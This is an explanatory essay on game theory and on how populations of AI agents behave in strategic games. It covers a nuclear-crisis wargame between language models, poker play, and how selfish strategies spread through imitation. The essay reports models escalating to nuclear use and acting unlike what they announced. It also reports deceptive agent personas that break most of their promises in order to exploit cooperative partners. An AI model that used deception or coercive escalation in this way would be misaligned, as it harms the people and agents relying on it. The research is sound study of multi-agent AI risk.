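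The economist Thomas Schelling analysed how a player can make its aggression believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. An AI agent might do the same by showing its partner an instruction that it has no power to override. This works only if the partner learns of the commitment before making its own, because if both commit at once, neither can back down to avoid the conflict.

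A threat to cause certain disaster is hard to believe when the disaster would also destroy the agent making the threat. Brinkmanship avoids this problem. One side keeps raising a shared risk, which neither side fully controls, until someone gives way. Suppose an agent can yield and get 1, or hold on and either collide and get 0, with probability r, or win 4. An agent that maximizes its average payoff holds on as long as 4(1 − r) is above 1, so it tolerates a risk of up to 75 percent. The risk-seeking agent tolerates up to about 94 percent.

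If both sides know how much risk each will tolerate, the less tolerant one should yield immediately, and neither runs any risk. Uncertainty about the other side's limit creates the danger, because it gives each side a reason to go a little further to see whether the other yields.

### A small chance of stubbornness

An agent can change how others act without being committed to pressing, as long as they think it might be. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small chance that one player is not purely self-interested can change how everyone plays a long repeated game. Their joint paper is about cooperation, while companion papers by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts are about firms that scare off competitors.

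The argument also works in a version of chicken where the partner moves first. Agent A meets a series of partners, and each can see how A treated the earlier ones. If a partner yields, it gets 1 and A gets 4. If the partner presses, A can either press back, leaving both with 0, or back down, giving the partner 4 and A 1. A stubborn A always presses back. An ordinary A facing its last partner would back down, because 1 is better than 0.

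Let q be the chance that A is stubborn. The last partner gets 4(1 − q) on average by pressing and 1 by yielding, so it yields only if q is at least 75 percent.

With two partners left, an ordinary A has a reason to press back, because doing so might convince the last partner that it is stubborn. If it always pressed back, the last partner would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium, when q is below 75 percent, an ordinary A presses back just often enough that a partner who has seen it do so is 75 percent sure it is stubborn. The overall chance that A presses back is then q/0.75. The second-to-last partner yields if this chance is at least 75 percent, so q only has to be at least about 56 percent.

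Each additional partner multiplies the required q by 0.75, so with 11 partners left it is about 4 percent. If A has 20 partners left and a 5 percent chance of being stubborn, the first ten yield, even though A is 95 percent likely to be an ordinary agent that would back down in a single encounter.

A reputation can support restraint in the same way. "Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma" models two players who know how many rounds they will play. Purely self-interested players would normally defect in every round. But if there is a small chance that one of them starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, self-interested players can do best by cooperating until near the end.

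All of this requires agents that can see the record of past encounters and reason backwards from the final encounter, so a reputation can't intimidate agents that remember nothing about one another.

### A nuclear-crisis tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, describes a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash faced each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models therefore had plenty of opportunities to build and exploit reputations.

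In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. Payne scored these actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions and 450 for the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

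Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then acted accordingly. Its opponents treated these announcements as credible and escalated past the point where it would follow. In the game of chicken, a player normally benefits from a credible commitment not to yield. GPT-5.2's credible restraint instead benefited its opponents, because an agent gains by escalating when it can reliably predict that its partner will yield.

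One scenario, about keeping the confidence of allies, gives a rough idea of how much the pairing mattered, though each result comes from a single game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played it for 40 turns without going above 125, an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude, the peak was 575, a nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland. GPT-5.2 itself never went above 250 in this scenario, so Claude alone determined how far that crisis went. When Claude faced Gemini, the peak was 850, a threat to destroy major cities.

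Gemini's unpredictability was less successful than Claude's more selective approach. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it described its erratic image as a deliberate tool. It won four of its 12 games against other models, while Claude won eight. Claude was reliable at low levels of conflict, but often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved.

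### What changed under deadlines

GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with deadlines. In one game against Gemini, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint made the surprise more effective, though Payne can't tell whether it had planned this.

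An agent can behave this way without liking risk. If it would otherwise certainly lose, it gives up nothing by gambling, unless it considers nuclear war worse than defeat. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes an explanation in which GPT-5.2 described its acceptance of risk as "high but rational under existential stakes".

The simulation also had accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the affected side knew that this was an accident. The rule builds Schelling's shared risk into the simulation, because each side can escalate towards all-out war without intending to start it.

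GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, after choosing actions scored at 950 and 725. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. Replacing the two accidental results with the actions GPT-5.2 chose lowers its median peak under deadlines from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

The effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from other differences between the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. Some of the deadline scenarios also strongly encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told that success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent could strike. In the mildest, a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2's escalation still peaked at 450 in one game and 725 in the other, but in that scenario the side with more territory at the deadline took everything.

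GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against another model, so its record of no wins could easily have been different. The instructions gave one of the two fictional leaders a high tolerance for risk, although each model played both roles over the tournament.

### Why threats didn't work

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from warnings to actual strikes. They de-escalated after 18 percent of moves at or above the first use of a nuclear weapon. Payne reports that threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

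No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating option that models chose was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 percent of their decisions. When they de-escalated, they used less force but didn't offer the other side anything.

Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard for models to choose, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation. A player that yields in chicken avoids a disaster, but in Payne's game a side that chose a less escalatory action than its opponent lost territory, and a concession increased the loss. Fighting at a lower intensity reduced military losses, but mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Over most of the range of actions, a side could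 therefore best protect its territory by matching or exceeding an aggressive opponent's escalation, which made aggression a strategic complement.

The models weren't given the numbers behind this rule, but they were shown how territory changed hands after each turn. A researcher could test whether they would ever concede by keeping the same models and scenarios but letting a concession secure part of the disputed territory.

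### Is it the game or the model?

In September 2026, League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* described a wargame that went quite differently. AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu.

In the first version, the two countries avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again defused the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red received an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

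League and Dawson propose that escalation in these games comes from the objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They contrast this with an argument by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell the two explanations apart. They also don't know whether their first two versions were calmer than Payne's games because the objectives were missing or because the models could choose their moves freely.

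The objective can't fully explain Payne's results, because different models behaved very differently in the same scenario. A fixed disposition can't fully explain them either, because GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently from one scenario to another.

In League and Dawson's third version, only Red's objective changed. If that change led to the use of nuclear weapons, one side's instructions were enough to cause a nuclear war in a crisis that both sides had previously defused. A model that looks restrained when it sets its own goals may therefore be the least restrained agent when someone tells it to win a dispute.

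### Six models at a poker table

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play with play among different models, in a game with much more data. Six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any amount they hold. Each model first played at a table with five copies of itself, then at a table with the other five models. The researchers ran 30 sessions of 100 hands per model in both settings.

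In self-play poker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18 to 23 percent of hands, meaning they voluntarily put in chips before any shared cards appeared, and raised the bet at that stage in 6 to 15 percent. GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent and raised in about 21 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. The differences between models were larger than each model's variation from session to session.

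At the mixed table, GPT-5.4 entered hands and raised more often than it did against copies of itself, while Gemini did both less often. The other four models showed no statistically significant change. The published win rates imply that GPT-5.4 entered roughly 53 percent of hands there and Gemini about 16 percent.

| Model | Hands won in self-play | Hands won at the mixed table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 30.8% |
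| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 8.1% |

In self-play, each of the six seats wins about a sixth of the hands whatever the model's style, so the share of hands won shows differences in style only when different models play each other.

Winning more hands didn't necessarily earn GPT-5.4 more chips. Its average gain from a winning hand fell from 413 chips in self-play to 130 at the mixed table, and the win rates don't count its losses in other hands. Poker only moves chips between players, so an aggressive player can't reduce the total the way an aggressive fisher can.

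Rong and colleagues describe the change at the two extremes as a form of social polarisation, but the models may only have been responding to the bets in each hand. They saw the current hand's cards and bets but no record of earlier hands, so they couldn't learn which opponent was aggressive or build a reputation. A model with a fixed rule for when to play would still enter more hands if its opponents raised less, because staying in would cost less. GPT-5.4 faced less aggressive opponents at the mixed table than in self-play, and Gemini faced more aggressive ones, so both could have changed their behaviour in the observed direction without changing their attitude to risk.

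The models did respond to the stakes. When the researchers raised the minimum bet from 10 chips to as much as 200, while everyone still started with 1,000, every model except Gemini entered fewer hands and raised less. Most models also became more cautious when they started with fewer chips than everyone else. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often when it started with only 100. A poker player with few chips can fold and wait for a better hand, an option GPT-5.2 did not have just before a deadline.

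## When a rare reckless strategy spreads and when it dies out

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose how many agents of each kind were in a group. Outside an experiment, those numbers can change. If one user's aggressive assistant gets better results than everyone else's, other users may switch to it, and an assistant that does badly may lose its users.

Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study animal behaviour, describes this process. An invasion is the growth of an initially rare behaviour because it earns more than the prevailing one. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price published conditions under which a behaviour resists every invasion. A behaviour S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of these conditions holds:

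- Against an opponent that plays S, an agent earns more on average by playing S than by playing T.
- Against an opponent that plays S, the two behaviours earn the same, but against an opponent that plays T, S earns more than T does.

While T is rare, almost every opponent plays S, so under the first condition a newcomer that plays T earns less than the agents around it. If both behaviours earn the same against S, S has to earn more than T in the rare meetings with T. The conditions apply to a very large population whose members meet in random pairs.

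### Invasion in a large population

Suppose a share s of the population presses in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. An agent that presses gets 4 against a partner that holds back and 1 against a partner that presses, so it earns 4(1 − s) + s = 4 − 3s on average. An agent that holds back gets 3 or 0 against the same partners and averages 3 − 3s. Pressing earns 1 more whatever the value of s, so it spreads until everyone presses and the average payoff has fallen from 3 to 1.

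The hawk–dove game has the same structure as chicken. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. Two doves share it, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win the prize or lose 6 from an injury, so each averages −2. If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 4h and a dove averages 1 − h.

A rare hawk earns 2 while the doves around it earn 1, so hawks spread. They stop spreading at one third of the population, where both types earn 0.67, a third less than doves earned before the hawks arrived. Above that share, hawks meet one another so often that they earn less than doves. If an injury reduced an animal's payoff by 20 instead of 6, hawks would settle at 10 percent and the average payoff would be higher, at 0.9, because fewer animals would risk the more dangerous fights.

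In the stag hunt, a rare stag hunter among hare hunters almost never finds a partner, so it earns close to 0 while the others earn 3. A rare hare hunter among stag hunters earns 3 while the others earn 4. Both behaviours are evolutionarily stable, and stag hunting grows only if more than 75 percent of the population already does it. Stag hunting, the bold behaviour, therefore dies out when it is rare, even though everyone would earn more if it took over.

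Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds, and some agents are copycats, which hold back in the first round and then repeat their partner's last move.

| Average payoff over ten rounds | Against a copycat | Against an agent that always presses |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | 30 | 9 |
| Agent that always presses | 13 | 10 |

An agent that always presses can't invade a population of copycats, because it earns 13 while they earn 30. A single copycat can't invade a population of agents that always press, but copycats spread once they make up more than 5.6 percent of the population.

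Chance can also make a population of copycats vulnerable. An agent that always holds back earns 30 among copycats, the same as a copycat does, so such agents can become common by chance. An agent that always presses earns 40 against each of them and can invade once they make up more than 63 percent of the population.

### Takeovers by chance

In a small population, luck can wipe out a newcomer with an advantage or let one with a disadvantage take over. The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's behaviour takes over a finite population. If all N agents always earn the same, each one's behaviour is equally likely to take over, so this probability is 1/N. Selection favours a newcomer if its fixation probability is above 1/N.

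In a widely used model of imitation, an agent looks at another agent chosen at random and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other agent earns and β is how strongly payoffs influence the decision. With β = 1, the agent has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 1 more than it does, and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 1 less.

Let dᵢ be the newcomers' advantage when there are i of them. The fixation probability of the first newcomer is then

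1 / [1 + e^(−βd₁) + e^(−β(d₁ + d₂)) + … + e^(−β(d₁ + … + d_(N−1)))].

In a population of ten that plays the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of pressing is always 1.33. This is slightly larger than in an infinite population because an agent never plays against itself. A single agent that presses takes over the population 74 percent of the time if β is 1 and 17 percent if β is 0.1, compared with a neutral chance of 10 percent. With β = 1, a single agent that holds back has about a 1 in 220,000 chance of taking over a population that presses.

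In 2004, Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg found a rule for games with two stable behaviours, played in large finite populations where payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom. Selection favours a single newcomer if its behaviour starts to yield higher payoffs than the prevailing one before a third of the population has adopted it. The threshold is one third because, during an attempted takeover, about a third of the opponents that the newcomer's type meets are of its own type.

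A single stag hunter among hare hunters fails this test because stag hunting does better only when more than 75 percent of the population hunts stag. Hare hunting does better once its share exceeds 25 percent, so a single hare hunter passes and has a better than neutral chance of replacing a population of stag hunters, even though stag hunting is evolutionarily stable. A single copycat in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma also passes easily.

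### Getting ahead by hurting rivals more

Mark Schaffer pointed out in 1988 that a strategy can win in a small population by harming the agent using it less than it harms everyone else. Biologists call this spite. Suppose five agents share a service and each finishes 10 tasks a day. One of them changes its settings, which reduces its own output by 1 task a day and the output of each other agent by 3. It now finishes 9 tasks and the others finish 7. Anyone who copies the best performer will copy this agent, even though it finished more tasks before the change.

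Now suppose there are ten other agents in two separate groups, and each of those agents still finishes 10 tasks. The agent with the new settings is behind, because the other 14 agents average 9.14 tasks. The harm it does to its four neighbours barely lowers that average.

In the collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents at a disaster risk of 90 percent. Every agent earned less than half of what Gemini agents earn when they play only with each other, but Qwen finished slightly ahead, with 9.52 units against 9.16 for the Gemini agents.

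With a seventh agent in the population, each Gemini agent would have a one-in-six chance of playing in a group without the Qwen agent. The Gemini agents' average would rise to about 11, and Qwen would fall behind. The researchers calculate that a single Qwen agent among five Gemini agents takes over the population 26 percent of the time, above the 17 percent expected if neither strategy had an advantage. In a population of 30, its chance is practically zero.

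### Which of five models would take over?

The researchers extended this calculation to all five models. They had measured each model's payoff at every split of the six seats between two models. They imagined a population of 6 or 30 agents that play in random groups of six and copy one another according to the rule above, with β = 1. New models arrive so rarely that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives. The table shows the long-run result.

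| | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met if a model is chosen at random | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| Leading model, population of 6 | Qwen (89% of the time) | Qwen (66%) | Qwen (47%) |
| Target met, population of 6 | 9% | 28% | 47% |
| Leading model, population of 30 | Qwen | Gemini | Gemini |
| Target met, population of 30 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group and faces the same total and the same risk, so whoever contributes less always ends up with more than the others. Qwen tended to contribute less than its partners. At a risk of 90 percent, selection in this small population lowers the average payoff to 10.6, compared with 12.0 for a model chosen at random.

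Missing the target is less of a failure when the risk is 10 percent. The average payoff at that risk is 19.5, higher than the 17.0 for a random model. Both are far below the 36 that agents would average if they contributed nothing and accepted the risk.

Grok disappears unless selection is very weak. Its large payments rescued groups of Qwen agents but left it with less than its partners. At a risk of 90 percent, a Gemini agent that joined five Grok agents averaged 29.6 units, while the Grok agents averaged 1.2. A group can't rely for long on a member that pays for the others if users copy whichever agent earns the most.

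Spare margin has a similar drawback, because it can let a reckless agent profit. Claude Haiku's groups could absorb one Qwen agent, so at a risk of 90 percent that agent earned 20.8 units, more than the 18.9 that Haiku agents averaged among themselves. Qwen benefited directly, rather than harming others at a cost to itself, and this gain would help it spread. As Qwen agents became more common, more groups would fail. The measured payoffs imply that the two models would earn about the same when there were seven Qwen agents in a population of 30. They could then coexist for a long time, as the two strategies do in the hawk-dove game. This would make it less reasonable to assume that every newcomer takes over or disappears before the next arrives.

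Gemini agents paid exactly their share, which left their groups no margin. A Qwen agent that joined them usually ruined its own result too, so its behaviour couldn't spread in a large population. The groups most vulnerable to a single replacement were therefore better at stopping the newcomer's behaviour from spreading.

Imitation can also remove a population's safety margin. Gemini contributed slightly less than Haiku and so earned more in Haiku's groups, 21.2 units to Haiku's 19.0. At that risk level, a single Gemini agent would take over a population of 30 Haiku agents about 90 percent of the time. Groups from the resulting population would always reach the target, but they would usually fail if one Qwen agent replaced a member.

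The ranking depends on which models are available. Without Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna takes over the population of 30 at the two higher risks, and at a risk of 50 percent its groups reach the target only 75 percent of the time. If β is 0.1 instead of 1, GPT-5.6 Luna also narrowly leads in the population of six at those risks. All the payoffs come from a single prompt, and deleting two phrases from it made Qwen pay far more.

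### A population of 512 users

A larger population helped the fair-share model, but Willis and colleagues found that cooperation usually collapses in larger groups. Their agents are programs that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote under the Collective and Selfish instructions. Each language model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. The researchers collected 512 strategies per model and instruction for each of three games, 9,216 in all.

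Each game lasts 20 rounds, and agents see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. The first game is the public goods game described earlier, in which contributions double and everyone shares them equally. In the second, each agent can keep one unit or contribute it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. In the third, agents take a little or a lot from a resource that grows back. If everyone takes a lot in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

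Willis and colleagues first tested how welfare depends on a group's composition, with 200 random groups for each mix of one model's Collective and Selfish strategies. The results differed between games:

- **Public goods:** Gemini avoided the collapse that Claude and GPT suffered. Its welfare stayed fairly high even in all-Selfish groups, because its Selfish strategies cooperated more often.
- **Threshold:** Welfare was highest when about half the strategies were Collective, since contributions beyond the threshold are wasted. Claude needed about 40 percent to do well, GPT 45 percent and Gemini 50 percent.
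- **Shared resource:** Gemini did well with any mix in groups of four. In groups of 64, even its all-Collective groups reached only half of the possible welfare range.

The most robust model in one setting could therefore be the weakest in another.

To study imitation, the researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one instruction. In each generation, every user's assistant plays four games in random groups. The user then sees another user's model, instruction and payoff, and may copy that model and instruction. Users can't see the strategy itself. Each choice of model or instruction also has a 0.25 percent chance of being replaced by a random one. The table shows averages across 100 runs, taken over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 percent at the lowest total the game allows and 100 percent at the highest.

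| | Public goods | Threshold | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The 23 percent in the threshold game is slightly below what a group scores when nobody contributes. If nobody in a group of 64 contributes, everyone keeps one unit and the total is 64. The lowest possible total is 33, when 31 agents contribute and the group falls one short of the threshold, and the highest is 160. A group with no contributors therefore scores (64 − 33)/(160 − 33), or 24 percent.

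The instructions also only partly predict behaviour. With groups of four, 44 percent of users in the resource game had a Selfish assistant, but welfare was still 91 percent. Nearly all of those assistants used Gemini, whose Selfish strategies did little damage in groups of that size.

### Why larger groups did worse

In the public goods game, an agent that contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only 3 percent in a group of 64. The agent therefore gains much more by holding back in the larger group, even though a contribution brings the same total benefit to either group.

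Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups also help because some of them contain only Collective agents by chance. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely Collective, while practically no groups of 64 are. Agents in these groups earn a lot, so other users copy them.

But when the researchers raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, which evens out this kind of luck, the results hardly changed. Retaliation may be a better explanation. In a group of four, strategies that stop contributing when someone else stops can leave a selfish agent worse off. In a group of 64, at least one member is almost always selfish, so these strategies would end cooperation immediately. More tolerant strategies would keep cooperation going, but a selfish agent could then exploit them. If the other 63 kept contributing, the selfish agent would earn 2.97 per round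 while each of them earned 1.97.

The results don't conflict with the collective-risk study, because that study varies the size of the population, while Willis and colleagues' simulation varies the size of the groups within it. In the collective-risk study, the population grows from six to 30 but groups stay at six members. Adding agents outside the group makes spite less effective, because a spiteful agent harms a smaller share of its competitors. Willis and colleagues keep the population at 512 users and increase group size from four to 64. With more agents in a group, each bears less of the harm from a selfish member, and retaliation is harder to target. A million assistants that share a service in groups of four could therefore behave very differently from a million that draw on one pool.

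Selection also differs in strength, although both studies set β to 1. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so a user with the worst possible payoff switches to an assistant with the best one only 73 percent of the time. In the collective-risk study, payoffs run up to 40 units, and a lead of 5 units makes copying 99 percent likely. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times stronger or weaker, larger groups still did worse.

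### Populations that play in pairs

Aggressive strategies do less well when agents play in pairs for a long time. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. Strategies from the same model then competed in a population of 12, where successful types replaced others until one type remained. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times for each combination of model and prompt, with and without a 10 percent chance that a player's move was reversed.

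| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Observed without errors | Observed with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies took over less often than expected by chance for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, even when they started as the majority. With errors, they took over more often than expected by chance for three combinations in each row.

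Errors help aggressive strategies because they disrupt cooperation between agents that retaliate. If one copycat presses by mistake, its partner presses in the next round, and the two then take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. Two cooperating agents get 3 each per round in this version of the game, but two copycats that make occasional mistakes average only 2.25 in the long run.

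A better-written aggressive strategy can also spread more easily, but it may be less harmful. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones took over an evenly split population 23 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. The rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round against one another, up from 1.00, so they must have cooperated in most rounds.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent tension with Willis and colleagues' results and leaves open whether the selection process or the population size explains it. The number of players in each game is another plausible explanation. In a two-player game, an agent can punish the culprit without punishing anyone else, and over 1,000 rounds it has plenty of time to do so.

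Some two-player games do not protect cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs that could read each other's code. One type aimed to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a third to use deception where it helped. The researchers then calculated how each type's share of the population would change if types with above-average payoffs became more common.

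In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types were both stable, so the starting mix determined which one won, as in a stag hunt. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins and lose 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour. The plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix in this game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because copycat strategies are simple to program there, while the Coin Game requires planning in space and time.

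### Messages can stop a deceiver or help it

Communication can change which type wins. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Gemma-3-12B a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each move again had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. To allow for sampling error, the researchers resampled their payoff data 2,000 times and calculated which types were stable each time.

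Without messages, the neutral type was stable in 86 percent of the samples and the deceptive type in 26 percent. With messages, the deceptive type died out, and the benevolent type was stable in 70 percent. Honest agents could explain an accidental defection and announce that they would cooperate again. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22 percent of the time with messages and 9 percent without. Deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, but their partners could refuse to cooperate in response.

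The result was different when four agents shared a resource. In each round, an agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste, and at least two had to clean to stop waste from building up. The harvesters split the apples between them. A deceptive agent in a group with three benevolent ones averaged 3.76 apples per round when the agents could not send messages and 7.13 when they could, while each benevolent agent's average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. The benevolent agents cleaned more often when messages were allowed, and they could not stop the deceptive agent from harvesting.

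Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't calculate how the types' shares would change in this game. But a single benevolent agent among three deceptive ones also did badly, getting 0.79 apples per round compared with their 3.32. Imitation would therefore favour deception whether it is rare or common.

A reckless strategy can spread without reducing the total harvest. In this game, a deceptive agent mainly changed who got the apples. When agents could exchange messages, a group of one deceptive and three benevolent agents collected 11.27 apples per round. A group of one neutral and three benevolent agents collected only 8.67, because its members cleaned more than necessary and left apples unharvested.

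### Do users copy what earns more?

All these population studies assume that behaviour that earns more becomes more common. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) gives one reason this might happen. People who can't reliably judge what a choice would earn them may copy someone who is visibly successful. Users of AI assistants are often in this position, since they rarely know how well a different assistant would have done for them.

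Users who copy success may choose differently from users who work out what is best for themselves. In a group of six Gemini agents at a risk of 90 percent, a user who understood the game would never switch to Qwen, because switching would cut their payoff by more than half. But a user who only compares results within a group that already contains a Qwen agent might switch. Spite can therefore spread only among users who copy success. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of user end up with an assistant that defects.

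Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and everything users value besides payoffs. Any of these could slow an aggressive assistant's spread, and a strong enough preference for considerate behaviour could reverse it. They present their results as describing where imitation leads and do not estimate how long it would take.

The studies also assume that each type's measured payoffs will still apply as the population changes. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change which action is best. Five models still changed how often they cooperated, some in opposite directions. When no number in the payoff table was above 1, all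 five cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative.

In these models, strategies spread mostly by having a high average payoff. But if users copy only the biggest successes, a risky strategy can spread even when it lowers the average.

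## When competition rewards taking risks as such

Suppose a safe agent earns 1 in every round, while a gambler earns 5 in 10 percent of rounds and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A risk-seeking agent with utility u(x) = x² would still take the gamble, because its expected utility is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, compared with 1 for the safe option. Whether the gambler's behaviour spreads depends on how users decide which agent to copy.

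Users abandon the gambler if they compare long-run averages. They also tend to abandon it if each compares one result with a random other user's, because a gambler earns less than a safe agent in 90 percent of rounds.

The gambler does much better if everyone copies the single top earner. In a population of 100 with ten independent gamblers, the chance that at least one of them wins and becomes the top earner is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the ten were copies of one model and all made the same bet, they would win or lose together, and that chance would fall to 10 percent.

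The gambler is eventually ruined if it reinvests all its wealth in every round, because each round multiplies that wealth by 5 with a probability of 10 percent and by 0 otherwise. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is the product of the multipliers, each raised to the power of its probability. Here it is 5^0.1 × 0^0.9 = 0. After three rounds, only one gambler in 1,000 has anything left.

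Staking everything each round would be ruinous even if the gamble were good on average. If a win multiplied the stake by 20, average wealth would double every round, but after three rounds one agent in 1,000 would hold 8,000 times its starting wealth and the rest would have nothing. An agent that staked only 1/19 of its wealth each round would either double its wealth or lose about 5 percent of it, and would grow by about 2 percent a round in the long run. If a win multiplied the stake by only 5, the best stake would be zero. Investors call the rule for choosing the best stake the Kelly criterion, and *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that it maximises what biologists call geometric-mean fitness.

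### When only the winner leaves copies

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that winner-take-all contests, such as patent races, favour risk-takers only under certain conditions. In their main model, a very large population splits at random into groups of m. Each agent draws a payoff from a gamble it has inherited. The agent with the highest payoff in each group leaves m copies of itself, and the others leave none.

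A behaviour takes over if, in every mixed group, the agents that use it win more often than their share of the group. One gambler in a group of five wins 10 percent of the time but makes up 20 percent of the group, so gambling becomes less common. In a group of 50, its share is only 2 percent. The table applies the model to the gambler and the safe agent.

| Group size | Gamblers in the long run | Average payoff |
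|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.59 |
| 50 | All | 0.5 |

Rare gamblers spread once groups have more than ten members, and they take over completely once groups have at least 35.

In small groups, how often a gamble wins matters more than how much it pays. Dekel and Scotchmer compare two gambles, each with an average payoff of 1, against a safe payoff of 1 in groups of two. A gamble that pays 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise usually beats the safe agent, so it spreads. A gamble that pays 2.5 one third of the time and 0.25 otherwise usually loses, so it dies out.

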